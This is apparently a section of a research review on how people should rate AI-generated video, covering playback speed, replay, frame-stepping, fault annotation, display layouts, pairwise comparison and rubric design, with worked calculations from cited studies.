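Slow motion seems more useful for questions of fact. Spitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which it helped referees decide whether there had been a foul, especially at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be pushing each other at once. It didn't help them choose the right card. Football's rules similarly recommend slow motion for facts, such as where two players made contact, and normal speed for judging the intensity of an offence.

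The same division would work for generated video. Raters could use slow motion to check whether a hand has six fingers or passes through a cup, and normal speed to judge whether the person holding the cup moves naturally.

### Faster playback, and getting used to slow motion

Results for faster playback are mixed too. In research summarised by Spitz and colleagues, elite Australian football players made more accurate decisions when clips ran faster than normal, possibly because the pace felt more like a real match. Assistant referees, however, judged offside less accurately in faster clips than in slower ones.

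Fast playback might help raters notice faults that span a long stretch of a video. At eight times normal speed, a character who leaves for 40 seconds is back in five, so the rater has less time to forget what the character was wearing. A gradual change in colour also happens much faster. However, showing every frame of a 24-frame-per-second video at that speed would require 192 frames a second. An ordinary 60-hertz screen can show fewer than a third of them, so many brief faults would never appear. Fast playback could also make characters who move too slowly look normal.

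Viewers adapt to slow motion, and Mather and Breivik say that normal motion can then look up to 30% faster than it is. Adaptation took about 30 seconds of viewing, followed by 5-second top-ups, according to Mather (2016) in *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, a comment on the experiments about intent. Inspecting a one-minute video at half speed takes two minutes, so the next video a rater sees at normal speed may look rushed. A study that uses both speeds should therefore collect judgements of natural motion first.

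No experiment seems to have varied playback speed for generated video. Researchers could easily run one by assigning speeds at random, asking separately about deformed objects and natural motion, and including real footage to see how often slow motion makes raters reject correct movement.

### What does replay add?

Replay keeps the motion intact and gives raters another chance to look. If a rater has a 30% chance of catching a brief fault on each viewing, three viewings raise that to

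$$1-(1-0.3)^3\approx66\%.$$

This assumes that each viewing is an independent chance to notice a flaw. A rater who watches the balloon burst all three times will gain less from replaying than one who watches the table the second time.

Replay also lets raters check their memory when judging long-range faults. When a character comes back in a blue coat, a rater may half remember a green one. Without replay, the rater has to guess whether the coat changed. Rewatching the earlier scene takes a few seconds and settles the question, so replay could reduce both false reports and missed faults.

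The best-known method with free replay is SAMVIQ (Subjective Assessment Methodology for Video Quality), which ITU (2007) standardized. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) still includes it. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe a single video window with playback controls, where the rater can watch an undamaged original and several damaged versions of the same scene as often as they like before scoring each one.

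Mercer Moss and colleagues cite a comparison of SAMVIQ with a single-pass method, in which raters see each video once and then score it. SAMVIQ was more accurate when both methods used the same number of raters, but it took longer and its viewing conditions were less natural.

That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replay. SAMVIQ also gives raters the original and lets them compare several versions of one scene, either of which could make their scores more accurate. Generated video has no undamaged original, so any benefit from seeing one wouldn't carry over. The result of comparing two methods can also depend on resolution. *Suitable methodology in subjective video quality assessment* tested two popular methods at three resolutions, from small pictures up to high-definition television, and found that the relation between their results changed.

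Comparing the methods with the same number of raters also favours the slower one, because the same budget would pay for more raters with the quicker one. If replay doubles the time per rating, a fixed budget buys half as many ratings. Replay then has to reduce the standard deviation of the scores by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, for example from 0.8 points to 0.57, to match the precision of the single-pass test.

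Allowing replay can make ratings more precise, and it can also help raters notice faults that hardly anyone sees in one viewing. If raters watch only once, doubling their number mostly gives a more precise average from people who missed the fault.

Free replay can make a comparison unfair, though. A rater who notices something odd in one video may replay it several times and find more faults, but watch the other video only once. Requiring the same number of viewings for both avoids this. With long videos, where raters use the progress bar to replay only parts, researchers can check the viewing log to see whether raters spent much more time on one video.

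### Why a kappa of 0.68 doesn't settle it

*GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) let raters replay generated videos and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, higher than in many studies of generated video. Seven graduate students judged 400 videos on 15 questions, such as whether the lighting was consistent and whether objects touched each other plausibly, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

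Everyone could replay, so there is no kappa for raters who watched once. The protocol also had other features that could have raised agreement:

- The clips lasted only one to five seconds, so there was little to forget.
- The raters had training with examples, and the definition of each quality appeared beside the video.
- They had only three possible answers.

Some of the agreement may also have been easy to reach. The final answer to the question about readable text was "not applicable" for 340 of the 400 videos. If the kappa includes those answers, it partly reflects agreement that a video contains no text.

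Zou and colleagues also had difficult cases reviewed a second time. For each question about each video, they subtracted the smaller number of yes or no votes from the larger and divided by the number of valid votes. If the result was 0.2 or less, two experts decided the answer. With seven valid votes, a 4–3 split gives 0.14 and goes to the experts, while a 5–2 split gives 0.43 and the majority answer stands. The experts could see the earlier answers, so their decisions weren't independent of them. But reviewing only the close cases takes much less work than asking every rater to replay every video.

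Researchers could measure the benefit of replay by randomly assigning raters to watch the same videos either once or as often as they liked. They would need to compare how many real faults each group found, since raters with replay might agree more just because they all went back to the most obvious fault.

### One frame at a time

A one-minute video at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. At two frames a second, stepping through all of them takes 12 minutes. Doing this for 50 prompts and two methods would take each rater 20 hours.

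Frame-stepping is the most reliable way to see a fault that lasts only a few frames. A rater can stop on a deformed hand, count its fingers, and find the frame where an extra one appears. *DAVID-XR1* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example generated by Google's Veo 2 in which a flamingo's right leg crosses in front of its left. The legs blur together briefly, and then the right leg continues as the left. At normal speed this may look like an ordinary step.

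Still frames can hide other faults. Someone falling too slowly can look fine in every frame. Stepping through flicker shows that the frames differ slightly, but not how annoying the flicker is to watch. Stepping can also produce false alarms, because a frame of real footage may show a blurred hand or a face halfway through a blink. A study that uses frame-stepping should include some real clips to measure how often raters report faults in them.

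Stepping through every frame is mostly wasted effort for long-range faults, such as a coat that is green in frame 200 and blue in frame 1,300. Within each scene, the coat looks the same from one frame to the next. A better tool would let the rater save a still from the first scene and place it beside one from the second.

Raters can save time on brief faults too. They could watch at normal speed, press a key whenever something looks wrong, and then step through one second on either side of each mark. Stepping through those 48 frames would take 24 seconds, so five marks would take two minutes instead of 12. But raters would step only through places where they already suspected a fault, so they would still miss faults that nobody can see at normal speed.

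### Recording when and where a fault occurs

Researchers can't tell from a score of 2 out of 5 what went wrong or when. If raters mark each fault in the video, researchers can check the marks, see whether two raters found the same fault, and tell a model's developers what to fix.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BrokenVideos*, marked damaged areas in 3,254 generated videos. They used SAM2, an AI model that outlines objects in pictures, in a process with four steps:

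1. An annotator moves through the frames and clicks on points that belong to the damaged area and points that don't.
2. SAM2 turns the clicks into a mask, which covers the damaged pixels.
3. SAM2 tracks the area and creates masks for other frames.
4. The annotator checks the masks frame by frame and corrects them.

Annotators marked about 336,000 regions, or roughly 100 per video. Lin and colleagues say the work was demanding, partly because annotators had to identify the type of each fault as well as outline it, and several types could overlap.

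Masks work better for marking a melted face than a missing object. One *BrokenVideos* category covers details that the video leaves out, such as a character's glasses. An annotator can mark the face where the glasses should be, but there are no damaged pixels to trace. If a video shows two versions of the same coat, both may look perfect, so it isn't clear which one to mark.

Ding and colleagues recorded less about the shape of each fault and more about why annotators reported it. Their dataset, DAVID-X, contains 416 generated clips, from under 2 seconds to 20 seconds long, and 337 real ones. For each fault, annotators recorded its type, the range of frames it affected, the coordinates of points on it, and a written explanation of why it suggested AI generation. Software divided the frame numbers by the frame rate to get times, so frame 1,008 at 24 frames per second becomes 42 seconds.

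The annotators recorded 1,562 faults in six categories, almost four per generated clip. Of these, 888 were objects that changed shape, size, colour or detail, and only 71 were unnatural movements. The models may have made few movement errors, but close inspection also makes changes in shape easier to find than unnatural movement, and Ding and colleagues applied a looser standard for movement to clips that resembled animation or visual effects.

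For long video, a single range of frames isn't enough. If the green coat appears at 0:05 and the blue one at 0:50, a mark from 0:05 to 0:50 includes 40 seconds when neither coat is visible. Two short ranges would be clearer, with a point on the coat in each and a note such as "green before leaving, blue after returning".

Comparing marks from different raters also requires some tolerance for timing differences. One common measure divides the time that two marks share by the total time they cover. If two raters mark the same three-frame fault but one places it two frames later, their marks share one frame out of five and score only 0.2. For brief faults, researchers could instead count two marks as a match if they are of the same type, in the same part of the frame, and within, say, half a second of each other.

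### Faults that viewers notice

Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *GeneVA*, wanted to record the faults that a typical user would notice, so they limited how closely people could search. Crowdworkers labelled 16,356 generated videos, averaging about three seconds each. Each video had to play in full before the worker could mark faults. Workers could then move freely through the timeline, choose a type of fault, describe it, and draw a box around it. They could report at most five faults per video, in order of importance.

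The limit of five was set because people in a pilot study disagreed about what counted as a fault. Workers may have taken it as a sign to concentrate on obvious problems, but it probably stopped few of them from reporting more, since they reported only about one fault per video. This is far fewer than in DAVID-X, but the comparison is weak evidence about the two protocols because the videos differed in length and came from different sets of models.

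Kang and colleagues paid for only one annotator per video so that they could cover more videos. As a result, their data can't show whether the first full viewing or the limit made annotators agree more. The data also can't show how many other people would notice a fault that one annotator reported.

After marking the faults, workers rated each video's quality from 1 to 7. Ratings tended to be lower when their boxes covered a larger share of the video, but the correlation was only −0.26, so the area covered accounts for about 7% of the variation in ratings. Area is a crude measure, since a small error on a face can be worse than a large one in the sky. Still, the weak correlation suggests that measuring how much of a video is faulty is a poor substitute for asking people how good it is.

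The reverse question is harder to answer with these data, because workers gave their quality ratings after searching for faults. Someone who has just drawn three boxes around a deformed hand may give a lower score than someone who only watched the video.

### Should raters be viewers or inspectors?

People often disagree about playback controls because they want the ratings for different purposes. If a leaderboard is supposed to predict which video people will prefer, raters should watch roughly as the audience would. If the protocol makes them find a malformed finger that nobody notices at normal speed, they will penalise the model for a flaw that doesn't affect the audience's experience.

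Ordinary viewing is a bad test for inspecting a video, because viewers miss faults that matter. An advertising agency wants to find an extra finger before the advert reaches a million people, because if even 1% of them notice it, that is 10,000 people. A developer wants to find it in order to fix it.

Ordinary viewing also varies with the type of video. Short clips on social media often loop, so viewers see them several times without pressing anything. Viewers of a four-minute story are more likely to watch once, and some will skip parts of it. A study of viewer experience should therefore copy the setting it is meant to predict, which may include replay but will rarely include frame-stepping.

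The purpose of the rating can decide which model wins. Suppose model A makes people move naturally but deforms a hand for three frames in every video, while model B draws perfect hands but makes people glide across the floor. Viewers watching once will probably prefer A, since most will notice the gliding but miss the deformed hand. Inspectors stepping through frames will find the hand every time and may miss the gliding, so they could prefer B. Both groups are right about what they saw, but averaging their scores would hide why they disagree.

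### Recording both answers

A protocol can collect both kinds of judgement in two passes:

1. The rater watches the whole video once at normal speed, without pausing.
2. The rater scores the overall experience and the naturalness of the motion, then lists any faults they remember. The software locks these answers.
3. The controls appear. The rater replays, slows down or steps through the video for a fixed time and marks each fault with its type, place and time, using two times for a long-range fault.
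4. Researchers report the first-pass scores and the second-pass faults as separate results.

Locking the first answers matters because inspection can change them. Mather and Breivik showed each official some incidents in slow motion first and others at normal speed first. The order had no significant effect on judgements of intent or on the choice of card, but officials judged contact as heavier when slow motion came first. The officials answered only after seeing both clips, so the experiment doesn't show whether recording an answer after the first clip would have helped.

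Inspecting one video can also affect how a rater watches the next. Someone who has just spent three minutes counting fingers will probably pay more attention to hands. To prevent this, researchers can have raters finish all the first passes before inspecting any video, although they will then remember less about the early ones. Another option is to use separate groups for the two tasks, which also stops viewers from expecting an inspection.

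Together, the two sets of answers can show which faults matter to viewers. Suppose inspectors find one fault in each of two videos, a deformed hand in the first and a changed coat in the second. If 4 of 40 first-pass viewers mentioned the hand and 18 of 40 mentioned the coat, viewers were much more likely to notice the coat. People may also be bothered by a fault they can't name, so researchers should check whether videos with rarely mentioned faults still get lower scores.

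The extra time depends on how many videos raters inspect. If the first pass on a one-minute video takes two minutes, including the questions, and inspection takes four, then 100 videos take a rater 10 hours. Inspecting a random quarter of them would cut this to five hours. Every video would still have a viewer's score, and the inspected quarter would give an estimate of how many faults viewers missed in the rest.

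## Should videos be shown side by side, in turn or alone?

A study can show each video alone, play two videos side by side, play them in turn, or put both in one player and let the rater switch between them, as Artificial Analysis does. The choice affects how much a rater has to watch at once and how much they have to remember.

No experiment seems to have compared all four displays for long generated video. The closest evidence comes from damaged video, immersive video and still images, so advice about one-minute generated videos rests partly on reasoning about what each display demands of raters.

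### What the rater has to watch and remember

Take two one-minute videos made from the same prompt. In video A, a woman in a green coat leaves the room at 0:10 and returns at 0:50 in a blue one. In video B, her coat stays green, but her hand deforms for an eighth of a second at 0:20.

| Display | Time to watch both once | Largest picture on a 1920 × 1080 screen | Age of A's opening when the rater answers |
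|---|---|---|---|
| Each video alone | 2 minutes | 1920 × 1080 | 1 minute |
| Both together | 1 minute | 960 × 540 each | 1 minute |
| In turn, A first | 2 minutes | 1920 × 1080 | 2 minutes |
| One player, hidden video paused | 2 minutes | 1920 × 1080 | 1 to 2 minutes |

A rater who sees A alone can watch the woman the whole time, but has to remember the green coat for 40 seconds. If they notice the change, they still have to decide how many points to deduct. They can't compare A with B, so the score depends on their own standards and on the videos they saw earlier.

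Playing A and B together makes differences in colour, sharpness or style easy to see. But the rater can look closely at only one picture at a time. If they alternate every two seconds, the probability that they look at the right video at some point during a fault lasting $d$ seconds, where $d$ is at most 2, is

$$\frac{2+d}{4}.$$

That is 53% for the deformed hand and 75% for a one-second fault. Raters always look at the faulty video at some point during a fault of two seconds or more, so playing the videos simultaneously should mainly make brief faults harder to detect.

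Showing videos side by side doesn't make long-range faults easy to catch. For example, a character's coat in video A might be green at the start and blue at 0:50. The rater sees the blue coat next to B's coat, not next to the earlier green one, and has to remember how two coats looked instead of one. If both coats started green and B's stayed green, the mismatch at 0:50 is a clue. But unless the prompt specified a colour, the coats may have differed from the start.

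When the videos play in turn, each gets the rater's full attention, but the rater has to remember faults in the first video for longer. For example, if a character's coat changes colour 10 seconds before the end of each one-minute video, the rater sees the change 70 seconds before the vote in the first video and 10 seconds before it in the second.

If a player lets raters switch between two videos and the hidden one keeps running, a rater who watches A for 30 seconds misses 30 seconds of B. If the hidden video pauses instead, the rater can see all of both videos but has to keep track of two interrupted stories.

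### Do people find more faults with one display?

*Detection of artifacts in clean and corrupted video pairs* (Williams, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2025) tested three displays. Five people looked for ghosting, compression damage and added noise in pairs of videos. They saw each pair side by side, toggled between the two, or used a split screen, which joins part of each video along a seam the viewer can move.

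Participants found about 25% of the corrupted pixels however the videos were shown. The type of fault mattered more than the display method, and ghosting was the hardest to find. Participants scanned a larger share of the screen when the videos were side by side, and only one participant's completion times differed significantly between display methods.

With five participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Counting pixels also differs from counting faults, because someone who marks the middle of a noisy patch has found the fault but marked only some of its pixels.

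There is a good argument for toggling between two pictures when they are nearly identical. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) explains that, for still images, showing both in the same place halves the area the eye has to search. The viewer doesn't have to look back and forth, and a small difference appears as a sudden change.

Two videos generated from the same prompt are rarely similar enough to compare by toggling between them or splitting the screen. They may show different women in different rooms, so toggling would change the whole picture, and a split screen would join half of one room to half of another.

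*To Slide or Not to Slide* (2026), a user study of immersive video, found that toggling did not work well when the areas of interest moved or the videos had different viewpoints. Eleven participants switched to side-by-side viewing in such cases. Six said that seeing both videos reduced their fear of missing something, and two said it meant they didn't need to recall details.

Watching both videos at once suited some tasks better than others. One participant could do it for very simple tasks but otherwise preferred to play one video at a time, even with both on screen. These preferences don't measure how many faults people found, but they suggest it makes sense to play generated videos simultaneously when judging colour and sharpness, and one at a time when judging consistency and story.

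Subtle faults can also lead to ties. In *VINCIE-NExT* (2026), ten raters compared 431 pairs of AI-edited videos side by side, with the source video and editing instruction also shown. They chose "tie" more often for consistency and visual quality than for following the instruction. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of seeing and comparing slow background drift and errors in individual frames, but adds that the two models shared a foundation and may really have produced similar visual quality.

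The raters agreed on 90.4% of answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.721. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement, so one of the three possible answers, probably "tie", made up about four-fifths of the total. Some of the agreement may therefore come from raters who all saw no difference, and showing the videos side by side could contribute to that if it makes subtle faults easy to miss.

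Looping the videos gives raters more chances to look. *AbsoluteDegradation* (2026), a study of film restoration, played a damaged clip above two restored versions in a synchronised loop. Ninety-three raters completed 15 comparisons each. The paid raters took a median of six and a half minutes, including the instructions, or about 26 seconds per comparison, which is less than half the length of a one-minute video.

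### When does a reference video help?

A restored film has a damaged original to compare it with. For generated video, researchers have to find or make something comparable.

In *Skyra* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), 25 trained annotators watched each five-second generated video beside its real counterpart, with the two synchronised. Video models had generated each video from an AI model's description of the real clip, sometimes with the clip's first frame as a guide. For each fault, the annotators recorded its type, time and position and explained what was wrong. They also marked the corresponding part of the real video and explained why it looked normal.

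The real video helped annotators separate generation faults from compression damage. If a fence shimmers in both videos, compression is the more likely cause, but if it bends only in the generated one, the video model probably caused it. Annotators still struggled to locate faults in some of the best videos, and their labels for poor videos were often noisy.

This display suits labelling better than measuring false alarms. The annotators knew which video was generated, so the task doesn't show how often they would have reported a fault in real footage they believed was AI-made.

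Showing a real video for comparison would add little in the case of the changing coat, because raters already know that coats don't change color. They need a reminder of how the same video began, such as a still from 0:05. A real video is more useful when raters don't know what normal looks like, such as how molten glass moves or how a gymnast lands. A reference is essential when the model had to preserve something, such as a character from a supplied picture.

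### Order and context

Television researchers call rating each video on its own a single-stimulus method. In a double-stimulus method, as Pinson and Wolf define it, viewers rate two versions or the change in quality between them. Mercer Moss and colleagues consider single-stimulus methods more suitable for long clips, because limits on working memory make double-stimulus methods less effective. They also say paired comparison removes this concern, because viewers can compare the videos immediately. Their argument is convincing when the videos play side by side, but less so when they play in turn.

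Single-stimulus scores are more sensitive to which videos the rater saw earlier. A mediocre video can look good after a terrible one. Engineers at Twitter (now X) found that mean opinion scores weren't consistent enough between sessions or precise enough to track small changes in picture quality. Scores from a double-stimulus method had the same problems, so the engineers developed a method based on pairs.

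Showing the videos in a random order for each rater stops the same model from always following a weak one. But raters can score fewer videos when the videos are long, so the effects of order are less likely to average out. If watching and scoring a one-minute video takes two minutes, a rater can score only 15 in a half-hour session, and one very bad video early on could affect many of those scores.

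Showing videos in pairs also produces order effects. Mercer Moss and colleagues cite some evidence that viewers are more sensitive to a drop in quality than to an equal rise. They also report that context effects were significantly weaker in a double-stimulus method that randomises the order of each pair than in one with a fixed order.

Suppose two models are equally good, but raters choose the second video 60% of the time. A model whose video always plays second will appear to win 60% of comparisons. If each model's video plays second half the time, both models win 50%. The individual votes still contain the bias, so two raters who saw the videos in opposite orders will agree 48% of the time.

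Position matters in a side-by-side display too. *FVV Live* (2020), which tested software that creates new camera views of a real scene, followed ITU advice by showing each pair twice, with the sides swapped the second time. Viewers sat far enough away to see both pictures without moving their heads. They watched 30 pairs twice in about 16 minutes, including voting. With one-minute videos, the same 60 presentations would take an hour before any voting, so swapping the sides between raters takes less time than showing every rater each pair twice.

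*Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) showed videos on two separate screens at different distances and swapped which screen was nearer, so that neither a preference for one side nor a difference between the screens could decide the result. All the videos looped, and viewers could switch to a reference video at any time.

### What studies of long video have chosen

Dalal and colleagues had raters compare their one-minute cartoons in pairs because they considered it hard to rate long videos directly or to rank many at once. They also asked about one axis at a time, so a rater judging temporal consistency didn't have to assess plot and aesthetics as well.

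Evidence from shorter material gives some support for comparing videos in pairs. *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (2023), a paper on image quality, cites several studies that found paired comparison more reliable and accurate than other methods. But Dalal and colleagues didn't test other methods on their cartoons, and raters have more to remember when comparing two one-minute stories than when comparing two pictures.

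Picking the best of three videos is even more demanding for raters. In *OmniMem*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 15 raters judge 50 sets of three 60-second videos, shuffled and without the methods' names. Each video followed six prompts, one for every ten seconds. For each set, the raters picked a winner on each of three axes. One axis was long-range consistency, and its definition specifically mentioned subjects that reappear after a long absence.

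| Share of choices | Text alignment | Overall quality | Long-range consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMem | 60.8% | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| MemFlow | 24.3% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| LongLive | 14.9% | 12.4% | 25.9% |

With three videos, random choices would give each method 33%, so these shares are not comparable with pairwise win rates. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption that a third option doesn't change the relative appeal of the other two, OmniMem's 56.1% for consistency would correspond to beating LongLive in

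$$\frac{56.1}{56.1+25.9}\approx68\%$$

of pairs and MemFlow in about 76%.

The raters' choices don't show which losing method was better. LongLive received more votes for consistency than MemFlow, but raters who chose OmniMem didn't have to name a second choice. If more than 57% of them preferred MemFlow to LongLive, MemFlow would win a direct comparison.

Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the three videos played together or in turn. Watching every set once would take each rater 50 minutes if the videos played together and 150 minutes if they played in turn. Watching them together would also require raters to follow three videos and a changing prompt at the same time. Two studies could therefore use the same written protocol but give raters very different tasks.

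### Why pairs multiply

With $N$ models, each model has $N-1$ possible opponents. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs for each prompt is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}.$$

The table shows the time to watch one-minute videos for 50 prompts, without any voting or replay.

| Models | Pairs per prompt | All pairs, shown in turn | Every video once, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
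| 5 | 10 | 17 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 | 45 | 75 hours | 8 hours |
| 20 | 190 | 317 hours | 17 hours |

Raters don't need to compare every pair of video models. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the Bradley-Terry model can estimate how often A would beat C. Comparing an excellent model with a terrible one also adds little information, because the result is usually easy to predict.

Zhang and colleagues used both ideas in a scheme that chooses pairs as votes arrive. They tested it on five models and 200 prompts, which make 2,000 pairs:

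1. Every model starts with the same strength.
2. Software scores each video on seven measures, including flicker, motion smoothness and aesthetics, and adds the normalised scores.
3. For each prompt, the software gives every pair a value that shrinks exponentially as the gap between the two videos' scores grows. It then adds up these values and puts the prompts with the highest totals, and so the most closely matched videos, first.
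4. People judge the first 200 pairs, and a Rao-Kupper model estimates each model's strength from their answers.
5. The remaining pairs come in batches of 80. The software skips some at random, with pairs of very unequal models the most likely to go.
6. The software updates the strengths as votes arrive. It stops when the ranking on every axis has stayed the same for five checks in a row.

Annotators judged an average of 1,068 pairs, or 53% of the total. On each of the six axes, the models ranked in the same order as in a full set of judgements by trained laboratory annotators.

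Part of the saving came from one model, Gen2, being clearly ahead of the others. Pairs involving Gen2 account for 76% of the skipped pairs that Zhang and colleagues list. Skipping them made the estimates of Gen2's scores less precise, but even the low end of its range was above every other model. If five models were nearly equal, the scheme would skip fewer pairs.

Anyone copying the scheme would have to choose when to run the checks, because Zhang and colleagues describe them as happening after every batch in one place and after every five batches in another. Five checks at the longer interval would require 2,000 pairs, but only 1,800 remain after the opening round, so the stopping rule could never apply and all the savings would have to come from skipping.

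Zhang and colleagues also forecast that the scheme's workload would grow almost in proportion to the number of models. They based this on simulations with two to four of their five models, so applying the forecast to a leaderboard of 40 is a long extrapolation.

Skipping predictable pairs can also leave faults in long videos unseen. Suppose the leading model wins nearly every comparison but changes a character's coat in one video out of 20. The ranking can be correct after a few dozen votes, when hardly anyone has seen the fault. A study also meant to catalogue faults should include inspection of some randomly chosen videos, regardless of how the models rank.

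### Newer ways to save comparisons

Active sampling chooses the next pair by estimating how much its result would improve the scores. A comparison between two evenly matched videos can supply at most one bit of information, while one that a video has a 95% chance of winning can supply at most 0.29 bits. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) used active sampling to test many kinds of distortion with a manageable number of pairs. In one-hour sessions, 77 people compared distorted videos side by side.

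X's adaptive paired comparison method plays two versions of a clip in turn, one of known quality. A similar method could work for generated video. Comparing each of 39 models with three fixed reference models would take 117 pairs per prompt, instead of the 741 needed to compare every model with every other. But two strong models might both beat all three references almost every time, and the results wouldn't show which was better.

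*Transforming Video Subjective Testing with Training, Engagement, and Real-Time Feedback* (2026) combines a chain of comparisons with checks on the raters. In its simplest form, a chain compares each version only with the next, so ten versions need nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. The 80 participants received either no training, a training quiz, or the quiz plus live feedback based on pairs with known answers. The quiz made raters more accurate on those pairs and less likely to call a tie, and feedback improved the data further. The experiment tested compression and similar damage, where researchers know which version should look better, but they usually don't know this for two generated videos.

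### When both videos are bad

TTT-MLP, the winning method in Dalal and colleagues' study, still made cartoons with obvious faults. Boxes changed shape between three-second segments, cheese hovered in mid-air, and a kitchen suddenly became much brighter as Tom turned round. The other methods' videos had similar problems. Elo scores only measure how methods compare with each other, so TTT-MLP's score doesn't show whether any of its cartoons were usable.

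Scores from 1 to 5 keep some information about how good each video is, which is lost when raters only vote for the better of two. A video that scores 5 beats one that scores 4, just as a 2 beats a 1, but an advertising agency might accept both videos in the first pair and neither in the second. Votes can record smaller differences, such as when two videos both deserve a 4 but one is visibly better.

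ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes a test in which expert evaluators scored generated clips from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs as good, same or bad. They used criteria that ByteDance developed with film directors. The benchmark had 300 text-to-video prompts and 300 image-to-video prompts.

ByteDance used the scores to place all the models on a common scale and the paired comparisons to find smaller differences. It discusses the two sets of results together and mentions no disagreement between them. For video made from text, Seedance 1.0, Kling 2.1 and Veo 3 were well ahead of Wan 2.1 and Sora. Kling had strong motion but followed prompts less well, while Veo looked realistic but had weaker motion. ByteDance was testing its own product, Seedance, so the same bias could have affected both methods even if their results agreed.

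A "same" vote can mean that both videos are excellent or that both are terrible. Splitting it into "both good" and "both bad" would help with ties, but not when a poor video beats a worse one. It is better to ask raters, after they vote, whether each video would be acceptable on its own. If model A wins 80 of 100 comparisons but raters accept only 10 of its videos, a developer knows that A is the better model and that it isn't ready to use. The extra question takes a few seconds, while collecting separate scores later would mean watching every video again.

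## How detailed should the rubric be?

Researchers can ask raters for one overall preference or have them check a video for a dozen separate faults. Of the papers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, ten asked raters which video they preferred overall, and some split quality into as many as 16 measures.

Suppose a one-minute video shows a woman in a green coat making tea in a beautifully lit kitchen. At 0:05 her hand has six fingers for three frames. She leaves at 0:10 and returns at 0:50 in a blue coat. An attentive rater who noticed both faults might respond like this:

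| Rubric | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Which of these two videos do you prefer? | This one |
| Several axes | How good are the picture, the motion and the consistency, from 1 to 5? | 5, 4 and 3 |
| Described levels | Which of these five descriptions of consistency fits best? | Level 2, "clothing suddenly changes colour" |
| Checklist | Which of these faults does the video contain? | "Deformed hand" and "changed clothing" |

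Researchers can't tell from the preference alone whether the rater noticed the coat. The 3 for consistency suggests that something changed, though another rater might consider the coat minor and give a 4. The checklist identifies both faults, but it doesn't record that the kitchen is beautiful or that the rater liked the video.

The evidence on how much detail to ask for comes from generated video, but the two experiments that changed the questions or the instructions used short clips from models that are long out of date.

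### When each axis has a different winner

Meta's comparison of its video model with Kling 1.5 supports using separate axes. Raters judged frame consistency, motion naturalness and motion completeness separately. Motion completeness covers only the amount of movement, so a video can win on it even if the movement is distorted or far too fast.

Meta's model had a net win rate of 13.5 points on consistency and −10.0 on completeness, both significant by Meta's rule. The two models were almost level on naturalness. Meta also had raters weigh the three aspects and pick the better video overall, and the models were on par.

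The ratings on separate axes show that Kling's videos had more motion and Meta's were more coherent. Meta attributes this to Kling sometimes producing unnaturally large, distorted movements. If raters had judged only the amount of motion, they would have rewarded those movements.

*MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when raters scored how objects moved in generated videos. On difficult prompts, HunyuanVideo-1.5 averaged 3.2 out of 5 for keeping objects consistent and 2.4 for physical plausibility, while LTX 2.1 averaged 2.0 and 2.9. Someone making an advert might choose HunyuanVideo because the product has to keep its shape. For a video of falling objects, LTX might be better.

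### Asking raters for a reason

Girdhar, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *EMU VIDEO*, tested whether raters agree more when they have to justify their choice. Five people judged each pair of roughly four-second clips, one from Emu Video and one from an older model, Make-A-Video. In the simpler version of the test, raters only picked the better clip. In the other, they also had to select at least one reason from a list:

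- For quality, the reasons were sharpness, smooth motion, recognisable objects and scenes, consistency between frames, and the amount of motion.
- For faithfulness to the prompt, the reasons were how well the content matched the text and how well the events over time matched it.

Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.004, which is practically chance, to 0.31. Three-to-two votes became 28% less common and unanimous votes 24% more common.

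These figures fit together if the percentages are percentage points and chance agreement is 50%. Five raters form ten pairs. All ten match in a unanimous vote, six match in a four-to-one vote, and four match in a three-to-two vote. Four-to-one votes must have risen by the remaining 4 points, so the share of matching pairs rose by

$$0.24\times1+0.04\times0.6-0.28\times0.4\approx0.15.$$

Dividing the rise in agreement by $1-0.5$ gives a rise in kappa of about 0.30, almost exactly the reported change. Two raters would then have matched about 50% of the time without reasons and 65.5% with them.

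The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving a reason. Girdhar and colleagues worried that non-experts wouldn't understand terms such as "temporal text alignment", so they also showed raters example comparisons for each reason. The examples alone might have produced much of the improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one more group that sees the examples but gives no reasons, and another that gives reasons without seeing examples.

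Giving raters a list of reasons for preferring one video could also make them agree by directing them towards faults that are easy to name. When raters preferred Emu Video to Make-A-Video, their most common reasons were sharpness and smooth motion. A rater who has just ticked "sharper" for a one-minute video may not consider whether a character's coat changed.

Researchers can make this less likely by basing the list on videos like those being rated. Girdhar and colleagues first asked internal raters to explain their choices between randomly selected clips in their own words, then grouped the explanations into categories. If researchers did the same with one-minute videos, raters might mention a character who came back looking different, and that could become its own option.

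Developers can also use these reasons to decide what to improve. In the few comparisons that Emu Video lost to Make-A-Video on quality, raters mostly cited the consistency of Make-A-Video's objects.

### Teaching raters what the words mean

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested how training affected raters recruited by a laboratory. Untrained raters answered a basic question for each axis, such as which video has more natural and smooth motion. Trained raters also read a guide that split each axis into two or three points to consider, with a worked example for each.

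The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the laboratory raters, and between them and paid crowdworkers.

| Axis | Laboratory, untrained | Laboratory, trained | With crowdworkers, untrained | With crowdworkers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 0.185 | 0.411 |
| Temporal quality | 0.178 | 0.288 | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Motion quality | 0.164 | 0.321 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.069 | 0.327 |
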